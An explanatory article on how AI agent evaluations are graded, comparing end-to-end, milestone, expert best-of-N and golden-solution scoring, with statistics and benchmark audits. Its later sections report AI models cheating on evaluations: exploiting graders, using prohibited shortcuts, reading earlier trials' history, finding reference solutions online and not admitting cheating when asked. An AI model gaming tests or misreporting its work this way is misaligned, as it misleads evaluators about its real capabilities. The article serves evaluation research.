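# Grading methods for AI evaluations: end-to-end, milestone, expert best-of-N and golden-solution scoring compared

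## What is graded, and the four ways of grading it

In an AI evaluation, an evaluator gives an AI system a task and scores what the system does. Scoring is almost trivial when the task is a question with a one-word answer. It is harder for an agent, which is a language model together with the software that lets it use tools and act over many steps. An agent may browse the web, write files and run programs for hours, so the evaluator has to decide which part of this activity to score.

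Evaluators have four main ways to grade an agent's work. They can check only the final result, or score the task stage by stage. They can also have an expert choose among the agent's proposed actions and measure how much help the agent needed, or compare its work with a known good solution. These methods differ widely in cost and accuracy. They also measure slightly different things, which is easy to miss because they all produce a number.

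### The parts of an evaluation

Anthropic's guide for developers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, defines most of the terms that evaluators use. A task is a single test with defined inputs and criteria for success. A trial is one attempt by an agent at a task. Evaluators usually run several trials per task because a model's behaviour varies from run to run. The transcript is the full record of a trial, including the model's reasoning, its tool calls and what the tools returned. The outcome is the final state or product of the trial. A grader is the code, model or person that scores the trial.

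The most important of these distinctions is between transcript and outcome. Anthropic's example is an agent that books flights. Its last message may read "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. A grader that checked only the message would pass the agent even if no reservation existed.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing systems) built on this idea. The agent handles customer service for an online shop or an airline, using tools to read and change a database. A second language model plays the customer. In one of the shop tasks, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If only the return or the exchange is possible, the customer prefers whichever saves more money and wants to hear both amounts. However the conversation goes,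 the agent passes if it makes exactly one change to the database, the correct return, and its messages include the figures 54.04 and 41.64.

Code can do this grading only because Yao and colleagues wrote each task so that the shop's or airline's rules and the customer's wishes allow only one final database. The human judgement therefore goes into writing the tasks instead of grading them. They drafted an instruction, ran a trial, read the transcript for ambiguities and reworded the instruction. They then ran each shop task more than 40 times and inspected the tasks with few or no successes.

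Other frameworks let the task writer decide how to check the agent's work. Harbor is a system for running agent tasks, and its documentation page *Task Structure* describes a task as a folder with a written instruction, an environment for the agent to work in and a test script. After the agent finishes, the script runs and writes a number to a file, typically 1 for success and 0 for failure.

Repeated trials give an estimate of the solve rate, the probability that an agent completes a task in one trial without help. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) defines it for a fixed agent configuration and a fixed grader. A change to either can change the rate, so it doesn't measure the task's difficulty alone. In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) graded whole runs under two rules.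 One rule checked only the final submission, and the other also required the correct value at every intermediate stage, in the planned order. An agent that reaches the right answer by an unplanned route passes under the first rule and fails under the second, so its solve rate on the same task depends on the rule.

### Code, models and people as graders

Graders can be code, language models or people. Code is fast, cheap and reproducible, but Anthropic warns that it can reject valid answers that do not match the expected pattern. A language model can grade open-ended work and catch nuance, but it costs more than code, its verdicts vary somewhat between runs, and developers need to check them against those of human experts. Human graders are slow and expensive.

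The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) publishes Inspect, a software package for evaluations with a range of ready-made graders. UK AISI's *Standard Scorers* describes one that checks whether an answer ends with the target text, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. Another tests whether two mathematical expressions are equivalent even when they look different. A third uses a second model to grade open-ended answers, with guidance on what counts as correct.

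The kind of grader is a separate choice from the method. The method determines what the evaluator compares with what, and the grader makes the comparison. τ-bench scores the final result with code. If an airline's supervisors inspected the finished bookings instead, only the grader would differ. Likewise, a script, a model or a person can judge whether an agent has completed the first stage of a longer task. In principle, any of the four methods can use any of these three graders, although one form of comparison with a known solution consists of arithmetic on the model's own probabilities, which is impractical by hand. A single task can also combine graders. Anthropic's example for a customer refund combines a check that the refund went through with a model's judgment of whether the agent showed empathy.

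### Where the four methods came from

Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out all four methods in a 2024 paper, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. Their tests covered persuasion, cybersecurity, self-reasoning (whether a model can recognise and act on facts about its own situation) and self-proliferation (whether it can maintain its own infrastructure and acquire the resources to keep itself running). UK AISI's *GDM Dangerous Capabilities* documents a public version of ten self-proliferation tasks, including setting up an email account, operating a Bitcoin wallet and implementing a research paper. The public version supports all the methods except comparison with a known solution.

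Agents at the time hardly ever completed such tasks. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) revisits an extreme case from the DeepMind results. The evaluators had divided the paper-implementation task into four stages and run the agent ten times at each. The agent failed all forty runs with each of two Google models, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

An agent scores zero whether it is one small improvement away from a dangerous capability or nowhere near it, so a row of zeros gives evaluators little advance warning. In *Dangerous Capability Evals*, a talk given a few months after the paper, Phuong (2024) explained that the team wanted to estimate when a model that fails today would begin to pass. Phuong listed three ways to measure partial progress: dividing the task into subtasks, having a human pick the best of several options, and, "when all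 else fails", measuring the probability that the agent assigns to a human demonstration. The team hoped for a "relatively continuous measure" that evaluators could plot over time and extend forward, instead of a benchmark's pass-or-fail result. The four methods therefore began as a sequence of fallbacks, each meant for cases where the previous one had produced no estimate.

That origin explains some of the methods' oddities. Three of the four are meant to get information from failed attempts, and they require assumptions that a plain count of successes does not.

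### One task, four measurements

Suppose an agent has to repair a broken program and then use the program's output to calculate a figure. It cannot start the second stage without finishing the first. It succeeds at each stage 1 time in 20, so it completes the whole task 1 time in 400. The evaluator does not know these success rates.

End-to-end scoring runs the whole task and grades only the outcome, here the final figure. It measures the 1 in 400 success rate directly, but an evaluator who stops after 100 trials has about a 78 percent chance of seeing no successes.

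Stage-by-stage scoring relies on milestones, which are stages of a task whose completion a grader can check. Evaluators use them in two ways. The first is partial credit, a score for the milestones the agent reached in one full trial. Of 400 full trials, about 20 would get past the repair and one of those would also produce the right figure, so the evaluator learns that most attempts end at the first stage. The second is the chained milestone estimate. The evaluator tests the repair on its own, then tests the second stage from a prepared state in which the program already works. A hundred trials of each stage would yield about five successes apiece, and multiplying the two success rates gives an estimate of the 1 in 400 without requiring a complete success.

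In expert best-of-N, the software samples a number of possible next actions from the agent at each step (16 by default in UK AISI's version) and lists them from most to least probable. An expert picks the first action on the list that would make progress. The further down the list that action is, the more help the agent has received. Evaluators measure this help in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The result for the example would be a total number of bits, and would not include the 1 in 400 figure. UK AISI uses the method only for milestones at which an agent has failed all ten unguided runs. An agent with a 1 in 20 chance of success would fail all ten about six times in ten, so these failures can reflect bad luck as much as inability.

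The fourth method starts from a golden solution, a known good solution to the task, usually written by a person. In the DeepMind version, the evaluator takes a written record of a correct repair and calculation and computes the probability the model assigns to that exact text. This probability will normally be far smaller than the agent's 1 in 400, because it covers only one wording of one route to the answer, while the 1 in 400 covers every route.

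### Two names with several meanings

"Best-of-N" more commonly means generating N candidate outputs from a model and selecting one by some scoring criterion, with no expert and no counting of help. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes this as a simple way to get better answers from a model. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives the exact form, in which the model produces N independent responses to the same problem, a reward model (a model that rates responses) scores each one, and the highest-scoring response becomes the final answer.

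Expert best-of-N has little in common with ordinary best-of-N beyond sampling. Ordinary best-of-N selects once, among finished outputs, to get a better result. In expert best-of-N, a person chooses at every step, to measure how far the agent is from completing the task alone. In the running example, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of 400 finished attempts is correct, but the selector still has to find it, and according to the survey, a larger N does not guarantee that it will. An expert who chooses each action can get the agent through the task in a single run, provided that the samples at each step include a useful action.

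"Golden solution" is more confusing, because its meanings all occur within the evaluation of agents, sometimes within the same evaluation. It can mean a text whose likelihood the evaluator measures, as in the fourth method above. Inspect has a function that computes the probability a model assigns to a target text given the text before it. This function appears on the same list as the functions that compare an answer with a target.

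A golden solution can also be a starting point. To test a later milestone by itself, evaluators need a state in which the earlier ones are complete, and Højmark and colleagues note that the DeepMind team used a human-written golden solution to create it. The solution is then used for the chained milestone estimate, and evaluators don't compare the agent's work with it. Højmark and colleagues mostly started later stages from the agent's own successful attempts at earlier stages instead.

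Finally, people use "golden solution" for a correct final result with which a grader compares the output, though "reference answer" is a clearer name. In τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, a trial succeeds when the final database and the required messages match what *Divergent Paths* (2026) calls the task's "gold specification". This is both end-to-end scoring and comparison with a reference, so the four methods can overlap. The original τ-bench shows how the two kinds of known solution connect. Each task has a record of the correct changes to the database, which is a golden solution of sorts. The grader checks whether the final database is the one those changes would produce and whether the agent's messages contain the information the customer needed, but it does not compare the agent's steps with the record.

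A known good solution can also be used to check the test itself. Harbor lets task writers store a solution script, which a dummy agent called the Oracle runs before any real agent attempts the task. If the stored solution fails, something is wrong with the task or the grader. Anthropic recommends writing such a solution for every task because it proves that the task is solvable.

### Bias and variance

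Comparing the methods as estimates of a solve rate requires two statistical terms, bias and variance. Bias is the gap between the true solve rate and a method's average estimate over many repeats of the whole evaluation. Variance is how widely the method's estimates scatter around that average.

Højmark and colleagues found a trade-off between bias and variance. Counting complete successes is unbiased, but when successes are rare, it takes an impractical number of trials to reduce the variance. For example, the true solve rate on the repair task is 0.25 percent. An evaluator who runs 100 end-to-end trials will usually report zero, occasionally 1 percent, and never 0.25 percent, although the average over many such evaluations would be close to the true rate. The chained milestone estimate and expert best-of-N both reduce the variance but introduce bias.

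## End-to-end scoring: counting complete successes

In end-to-end scoring, the evaluator first fixes the task, the grader and the agent's budget of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), time and computing resources. The agent then attempts the task N times, and the evaluator reports the number of successes divided by N. Højmark and colleagues ran 100 attempts per task, allowed up to 30 messages in each, and counted running out of messages as a failure.

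Each trial should start from a fresh copy of the environment. Anthropic found that its model Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the version history left by earlier trials. Shared conditions can also lower scores, as when many trials fail together because a machine runs short of memory. Anthropic also advises grading what the agent produced instead of the steps it took, because agents regularly find valid approaches the test's designers did not foresee.

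### Why the count is unbiased, and how far it scatters

End-to-end scoring gives each trial 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If the solve rate is p, a trial's expected score is p, and so is the expected average of any number of trials. The average is therefore an unbiased estimate of the solve rate as the grader defines it. If the grader accepts some bad results, the average estimates how often the grader passes a trial rather than how often the trial truly succeeds.

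A single trial has variance p(1−p). The variances of independent trials add, and dividing the total score by N divides its variance by N², so the estimate has variance p(1−p)/N. The square root of this, the standard deviation, is the typical size of the error. For the repair task from the previous section, 100 trials give a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, twice the solve rate.

Both results depend on conditions that are easy to violate. The evaluator has to choose N in advance. An evaluator who instead stops at the first success and reports one divided by the number of trials will report an average of 1.5 percent for the repair task, six times the true rate. The variance formula also requires independent trials. If shared conditions give every pair of trials a correlation of 0.1, 100 trials estimate the success rate only about as precisely as 9 independent ones.

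### Rare successes and records with none

In 100 trials of the repair task, there is a 78 percent chance of seeing no success and about a 20 percent chance of seeing exactly one, in which case the reported rate of 1 percent is four times too high. At a true success rate of p, the first success takes 1/p trials on average, or 400 here. Reducing the standard deviation of the measured rate to a quarter of the true rate takes about 6,400 trials, which at an hour each would occupy one machine for almost nine months.

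Less extreme rates are also hard to estimate precisely. In the hardest task that Højmark and colleagues ran, the agent had to modify a small program, run it, and modify it again based on the output. It reached the right final answer in 3 of 100 trials. The exact 95 percent confidence interval is about 0.6 to 8.5 percent, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth of the estimate to nearly three times the estimate.

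Even when every trial fails, the results give an upper bound on the true success rate, p. The probability that N independent trials all fail is (1−p)^N. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95 percent upper bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/N). If the true rate were any higher, N failures in a row would happen less than 5 percent of the time. For large N, the bound is close to 3/N.

| Trials, all failed | 95% upper bound on the solve rate | Chance of this record if the true rate is 1 in 400 |
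|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 98% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 78% |
| 400 | 0.75% | 37% |
| 1,200 | 0.25% | 5% |

Ten failures therefore rule out very little, since an agent that succeeds one time in five would fail all ten trials about 11 percent of the time. Even a hundred failures are consistent with a success rate of 3 percent, which is twelve times the true rate in the example and may be too high for a dangerous capability. Records of which milestones the agent reached can sometimes support tighter bounds. The bound from failures alone holds only if the task is solvable and the grader works, and Anthropic warns that when a frontier model scores zero over many trials, the task is usually broken.

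### Succeeding at least once and succeeding every time

A 75 percent solve rate may be fine for a programmer who can throw away bad attempts, but it is poor for an airline whose customers get one attempt each. Evaluators therefore use two further measures. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k trials succeeds, and pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k") is the probability that all k succeed. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with τ-bench because customer service depends on consistency. With a solve rate of 75 percent, pass@3 is 98 percent and pass^3 is 42 percent.

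As with ordinary best-of-N, a high pass@k is only useful if someone can recognise the successful attempt. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes pass@k as the score that results when an oracle who knows the tests picks the best of k samples. One version of the code-writing model Codex solved 37.7 percent of a set of programming problems with a single sample. With 100 samples per problem, at least one was correct for 77.5 percent of the problems. Picking the sample to which the model assigned the highest average probability, which doesn't require the tests, gave a correct answer for only 44.5 percent.

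Chen and colleagues estimate pass@k from n trials with c successes as 1 − C(n−c,k)/C(n,k), where C(a,b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k recorded trials that contain no success. With 3 successes in 10 trials and k = 5, 21 of the 252 possible groups contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252, or 0.917. They showed that the simpler formula 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, which gives 0.832 here, is biased.

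The naive figure would be right if the true rate were known to be 30 percent, but the evaluator only has an estimate. Pass@k falls more when the estimate is too low than it rises when the estimate is too high by the same amount, so the naive formula is too low on average. If the true rate is 30 percent and an evaluator repeats the ten-trial experiment many times, the naive formula averages 0.760 and the unbiased one averages the correct 0.832. A single unbiased estimate can still be wrong, as 0.917 would be here.

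The corresponding estimate of pass^k is C(c,k)/C(n,k). The same record of 3 successes in 10 gives 0.067 for pass^2 and zero for pass^5, because there are fewer than five successes.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that both estimators assume earlier attempts leave the environment unchanged for later ones. Trials can also share hidden conditions, and *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that pass^k is then at least as high as the solve rate raised to the power k, and usually higher. Suppose an agent always succeeds on a fast server and succeeds half the time on a slow one, and each batch of three trials is equally likely to run on either. The overall solve rate is 75 percent, but all three trials succeed 56 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent if the trials were independent. An evaluator who notices such a gap has reason to look for a shared condition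 before treating the trials as independent.

### How many repeats a benchmark needs

Many published scores come from running an agent once on each task of a benchmark and reporting the share it solved. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much such a score varies when the setup stays the same. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with automated tests for the fixes. They combined three models with two scaffolds (the software that turns a model into an agent) and two settings for the randomness of the model's output. They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on the full set, for a total of 60,000 trials. Within a combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

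Setting randomness to zero did not help, because small numerical differences in the computation still occasionally change a word. In one pair of runs at that setting, the model's outputs were identical for 93 tokens and then differed slightly in wording. One run then searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

The repeated runs also show differences between tasks that a benchmark average conceals. One agent, the model DeepSWE-preview in a scaffold called R2E-Gym, solved 34.4 percent of tasks on average. If it had the same chance of solving every task, then in five attempts it would solve 88 percent of tasks at least once and about 0.5 percent every time. It actually solved 52.9 percent at least once and 15.5 percent every time. Its solve rate must therefore vary widely, with some tasks solved almost always and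 many others almost never.

Uneven solve rates also affect the error bars. If all 500 tasks had the same solve rate, the variance formula would predict a standard deviation of 2.1 points for this agent's score. The ten runs had a standard deviation of only 1.5 points, because tasks that the agent always or never solves add no noise between runs. The larger figure is still useful if the tasks are treated as a sample from a wider population of possible tasks, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats benchmark questions. The choice of tasks is then another source of error, and repeating the same tasks cannot reduce it.

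Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that at a typical level of noise, an evaluator needs about 9 runs of each agent to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 2-point difference. Detecting a 1-point difference takes 36 runs, because halving the difference quadruples the number needed. A single run can be enough for a 10-point difference.

Someone comparing agents on a single task of their own can't average out the noise over 500 tasks. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) studied this case in *Identical Runs, Different Results* by having agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each and scored each resulting program on the accuracy of its predictions. When they compared pairings on three runs apiece, the weaker one came out ahead 28 to 44 percent of the time. Telling the agents apart would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.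 However, keeping the best of three valid programs reliably gave a better program than a single attempt did.

Scores also vary between runs outside programming. In ten full reruns of *GameWorld* (2026), a benchmark of 34 video games, one agent averaged a success rate of 12.7 percent with a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points. On one office-software task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), runs from the same starting state earned between 0 and 68 percent of the available points.

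More data does not settle every comparison. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed results from 22 benchmarks and estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the rankings would hold up under new conditions. Rankings of fixed combinations of model and scaffold scored 0.94 to 0.99. These rankings can be reliable even though single runs are noisy, because systems on a leaderboard often score far apart and the disputes concern those with similar scores. Rankings of the underlying models scored only 0.15 to 0.84. Even unlimited similar tasks would have raised these scores by at most about 0.10, because too few scaffolds had been tried with each model.

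### A solve rate is relative to a budget

Every trial has a budget, and an agent that runs out before finishing is usually scored as having failed. The solve rate is therefore the probability of success within that budget. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far more tokens than usual on five benchmarks. The gains below are averages over the models, measured from the typical budget in published evaluations, or from the top of the typical range.

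| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

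Some of these gains came from resubmitting answers rather than from longer thinking. The models could submit many answers in one trial, and on the benchmarks with pass-or-fail scoring, a trial counted as solved if any of them was right. Such a score is closer to pass@k than to the chance that the agent's final answer is right. In half the trials, the models also received feedback on whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or only the last submission in the trials without feedback, solve rates fell on most of the benchmarks.

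Tight token budgets lower scores most on long tasks. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that in cybersecurity and software engineering, the tokens an agent needs rise with the time a skilled person would take. About 8 percent of the institute's cybersecurity tasks yielded no success until the budget reached 10 million tokens. The budget also affects a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete with a given probability. The best models' 80 percent horizon on these tasks rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 when the budget went from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more than older ones, so comparing generations at a small budget can understate progress. However, large budgets are expensive. In related tests, UK AISI found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points, so a steady rise in the score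 requires exponentially more tokens.

The budget also includes computing hardware. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes running one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six settings for memory and processing limits. The score was 6 points higher with no limits than with the recommended limits strictly enforced. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the extra resources mostly prevented crashes in trials that would have failed anyway. Beyond that, they let the agent use methods that had been impossible, such as installing large software packages.

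For Terminal-Bench 4.0, the team used the same approach to choose limits that rarely affect the result, and gave every task eight hours. The team now treats any change to an agent's resources as requiring a new major version, and reruns the trials instead of carrying over old scores.

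## When an automatic pass or fail is wrong

Running more trials reduces sampling noise but does not correct a grader that makes the same mistake every time. A grader gives a false pass when it accepts a bad result, perhaps because its tests do not cover the part of the program that the agent broke. It gives a false fail when it rejects a good result, perhaps because the agent rounded a number differently from the stored answer.

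If the true solve rate is p, and the grader rejects a share a of good results and accepts a share b of bad ones, the reported pass rate settles at p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b over many trials. More trials narrow the confidence interval around that figure, so the interval can end up excluding the true rate.

In the repair task, the agent truly succeeds 1 time in 400. A grader that accepts 1 bad result in 100 and rejects no good ones would report a pass rate of about 1.25 percent, five times the true rate, and four out of five passes would be false. Wrongly rejecting 1 good result in 100 would hardly change the pass rate. False passes matter so much here because nearly every trial produces a bad result that the grader could wrongly accept. For an agent that succeeds nine times in ten, false fails distort the pass rate more. False passes are especially a problem when an evaluator asks only whether the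 agent ever succeeds, because over 100 trials of the repair task this grader has a 63 percent chance of producing at least one.

### Code that passes the tests but not the review

The tests in SWE-bench Verified check whether a code change fixes the reported issue without breaking other functions the tests cover. Project maintainers usually want more than that before they accept a change. In March 2026, METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, published a study of this difference.

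METR recruited four active maintainers, the developers who decide which changes enter a project, from three of the benchmark's twelve projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest). They reviewed 296 pull requests (proposed code changes) by agents built on five models, covering 95 of the 500 issues. METR did not tell them whether a model or a person wrote each change. They either accepted each change or requested revisions and gave a reason.

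Maintainers' decisions are partly subjective, so METR also mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model with 34 percent of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50 percent. The automatic scores needed no adjustment because every human patch passes the tests.

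On average, the automatic score was 24.2 percentage points above the maintainers' adjusted score and 34.9 points above their unadjusted score. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after allowing for inconsistency in their decisions.

The adjustment assumes that maintainers wrongly reject good AI patches as often as good human ones. It also rests on only 47 patches, so the true baseline could plausibly lie anywhere from about 53 to 81 percent, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The average gap would be about 15 points with the lower baseline and about 30 with the higher one, so it remains substantial in either case.

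Whether a patch that passes the tests but is rejected by maintainers counts as a false pass depends on what the score is supposed to show. If it is supposed to show that the bug is gone, a patch that works but ignores the project's style is a true pass, and only patches rejected for failing to fix the issue or for breaking other code are false passes. If it is supposed to show that an agent can do a developer's work unaided, all the rejected patches are false passes. The choice affects how much models appear to improve. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, the share of patches that maintainers accepted barely rose, but many more patches passed the tests and fell short only on code quality.

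The choice of grader also changes the estimated time horizon. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, METR estimated a 50 percent time horizon of about 50 minutes with the automatic grader and about 8 minutes with the maintainers' decisions. These estimates are less stable than METR's usual ones because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths. METR found only weak evidence that the maintainers' acceptance rate was rising more slowly than the automatic score.

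METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt, while human developers usually revise a change in response to comments. Better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems. Because METR had restored the projects to old versions, the maintainers had no working test pipeline and had to trust METR that the patches had passed. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and several generations of models have since surpassed it.

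An earlier, smaller study had similar results. In METR's August 2025 *Research Update*, an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken human developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the human-written tests 38 percent of the time (±19 points). METR staff reviewed 15 of its pull requests and judged that none could be merged without changes.

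Only 4 of those 15 had passed the tests. One of the four had a fault in its core function, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make each of them mergeable, about a third of the time the original work took. A score of zero therefore hides much useful work. In the March study, METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests and still found a large gap, so missing tests alone cannot explain the result.

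### Good work that the grader rejects

CORE-Bench asks agents to reproduce the results of published studies from their code and data. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42 percent on it. A researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", some instructions were ambiguous, and some tasks involved randomness that made an exact match impossible. Anthropic fixed these faults and switched to a less constrained scaffold, and the score rose to 95 percent. Because Anthropic also changed the scaffold, it is unclear how much of the 53-point rise came from the grading.

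A faulty grader can also rank agents in the wrong order. The instructions for some tasks in METR's time-horizon suite set a score for agents to reach, but the grader passed only agents that exceeded it. This penalised Claude models for following the instructions, while models that ignored the stated goal scored better. Running more trials would have made the ranking look more certain without correcting it.

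It is not always clear whether a rejection is a mistake. On a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The grader rejected the solution because it accepts only one final database state, and the task writer had not foreseen this approach. Anthropic says the model failed the task as written but found a better solution for the customer, though the airline might object to it.

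The largest public audits of false fails come from OpenAI. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, selected because OpenAI's model o3 had not consistently solved them in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or the description for 59.4 percent of the 138.

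In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description did not mention, so a working solution that used another name failed. In a further 18.8 percent, the tests covered functions that the description left out. One task described a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three. The remaining faults fit neither group.

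The 59.4 percent applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it had chosen because they were hard. That share comes to about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark. An agent that solved every problem except those 82 would score about 84 percent. The best published score at the time was 80.9 percent, which left little room for real improvement to show.

METR had found few false fails on the same benchmark. The maintainers in its study looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found valid patches for only one of the issues. The two results are compatible because METR's sample was small and not random, while OpenAI had looked where faults were most likely. They also counted different things, since OpenAI counted faulty problems and METR counted good patches that the grader had rejected. A problem with unfair tests doesn't add to METR's count if the agent's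 patch was bad anyway.

OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the problems and their solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not explicitly specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from a later release of the software. Unfair tests favor models trained on the original fix, because those models can reproduce the required details from memory. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

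OpenAI withdrew that recommendation after its later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30 percent of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were also broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents and a researcher confirmed 200 of these as broken, and a separate review by engineers, five to a task, counted 249. Some faults produced false passes instead of false fails. The engineers judged that tests that checked too little were the main problem in 9.4 percent of all the tasks.

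In the first audit, the engineers used 64 runs of one model to identify which problems to inspect, although repeated trials could not correct the unfair tests.

### Agents that exploit the grader

Most false passes are accidents, but an agent can also get one by exploiting a weakness in the task or its environment. The false-pass rate then depends on the agent as well as the grader, so an agent that is better at finding weaknesses can score higher without being better at the task.

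UK AISI reported in July 2026 that every model it had tested for cheating tried to cheat. The tests were cybersecurity tasks in which an agent has to find a hidden string inside a simulated computer system. Unless the agent could not have obtained the string another way, finding it does not prove that the agent carried out the attack. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the five models used shortcuts, workarounds or prohibited actions, and that the rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1 percent. The models often did not mention cheating in their written reasoning and did not reliably admit to it when asked, so an evaluator also has to check what the agent did.

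Evaluators who detect cheating still have to decide how to score it. METR (2026) faced this decision in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks. It detected cheating at a higher rate than for any public model it had tested with the same type of agent. R&D World reports the 50 percent time horizons that result from three ways of treating the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
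|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours |

None of these ways of scoring cheating attempts gives the true figure, and METR did not regard any of the results as robust. Counting an attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to do the task properly. Counting it as a success treats the exploit as the skill the task was meant to test. Leaving the attempts out removed the data for several of the longest tasks, which matter most for a model with a long time horizon.

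Hiding the tests from the agent prevents it from writing code that only satisfies those tests. METR did this in its August 2025 study, but in several runs the agent found the original human solution online. METR spotted these runs by reading the agent's work, and excluded them.

### Grading by what an expert would accept

One response to these problems is to grade a code change by whether an expert would accept it, rather than by whether it passes the tests. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, takes this approach in its FrontierCode benchmark. Maintainers write the criteria in advance, spending more than 40 hours on each task, and software tests and a language model then apply them, so the maintainers don't review each finished change (Lu, Pan and colleagues, *Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026). Some criteria are blockers, which cover faults that would stop a maintainer from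 merging the change. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Criteria such as readability usually only raise or lower the score.

Several of the checks address the errors that OpenAI and METR found. The agent's own tests must fail on the original, broken code, which shows that they can detect the bug. A language model can adapt the benchmark's tests to the names an agent chose, so that a working solution does not fail just because a function has a different name. Before a task enters the benchmark, its author tries to pass it with a deliberately lazy or incorrect solution, then writes a valid but unusual solution to see whether it fails.

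Lu and colleagues report an 81 percent improvement over SWE-Bench Pro, but they describe it as a reduction in false passes in one place and in all grading errors in another. The figure is also the company's measurement of its own product.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43 percent more blocking criteria per set of tasks than its predecessor. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5 percent, compared with 54.6 percent on version 1.1. The new criteria put more weight on thoroughness, which means meeting unstated requirements that an agent can infer from the instructions and existing code. For example, if the prompt describes a bug in one place and the same bug exists in a related place, a thorough agent fixes both.

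Cognition deliberately enforces unstated requirements that it thinks an agent can infer. This is close to what OpenAI counted as a fault in its audits, where it considered a task broken if hidden tests enforced a requirement that an agent could not reasonably infer. For every task, experts have to judge which unstated requirements an agent can reasonably be expected to infer.

One task from the first version shows how fine the judgement can be. Claude Opus 4.8 had to create one function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. For warnings of several lines, it used the new function for the first line and printed the rest directly. The output was identical, but the change failed a blocking criterion. The maintainer objected that the code would go wrong if someone later changed where the function sends its output. A user who only wanted correct warnings would call this a false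 fail, but a maintainer who has to look after the program for years would not.

Accepted human work is also an imperfect standard. In 80 percent of FrontierCode 2.0's tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, and Cognition says its reviews often uncovered subtle problems in the merged code. Similarly, METR found that maintainers accepted only 68 percent of patches their own projects had already merged.

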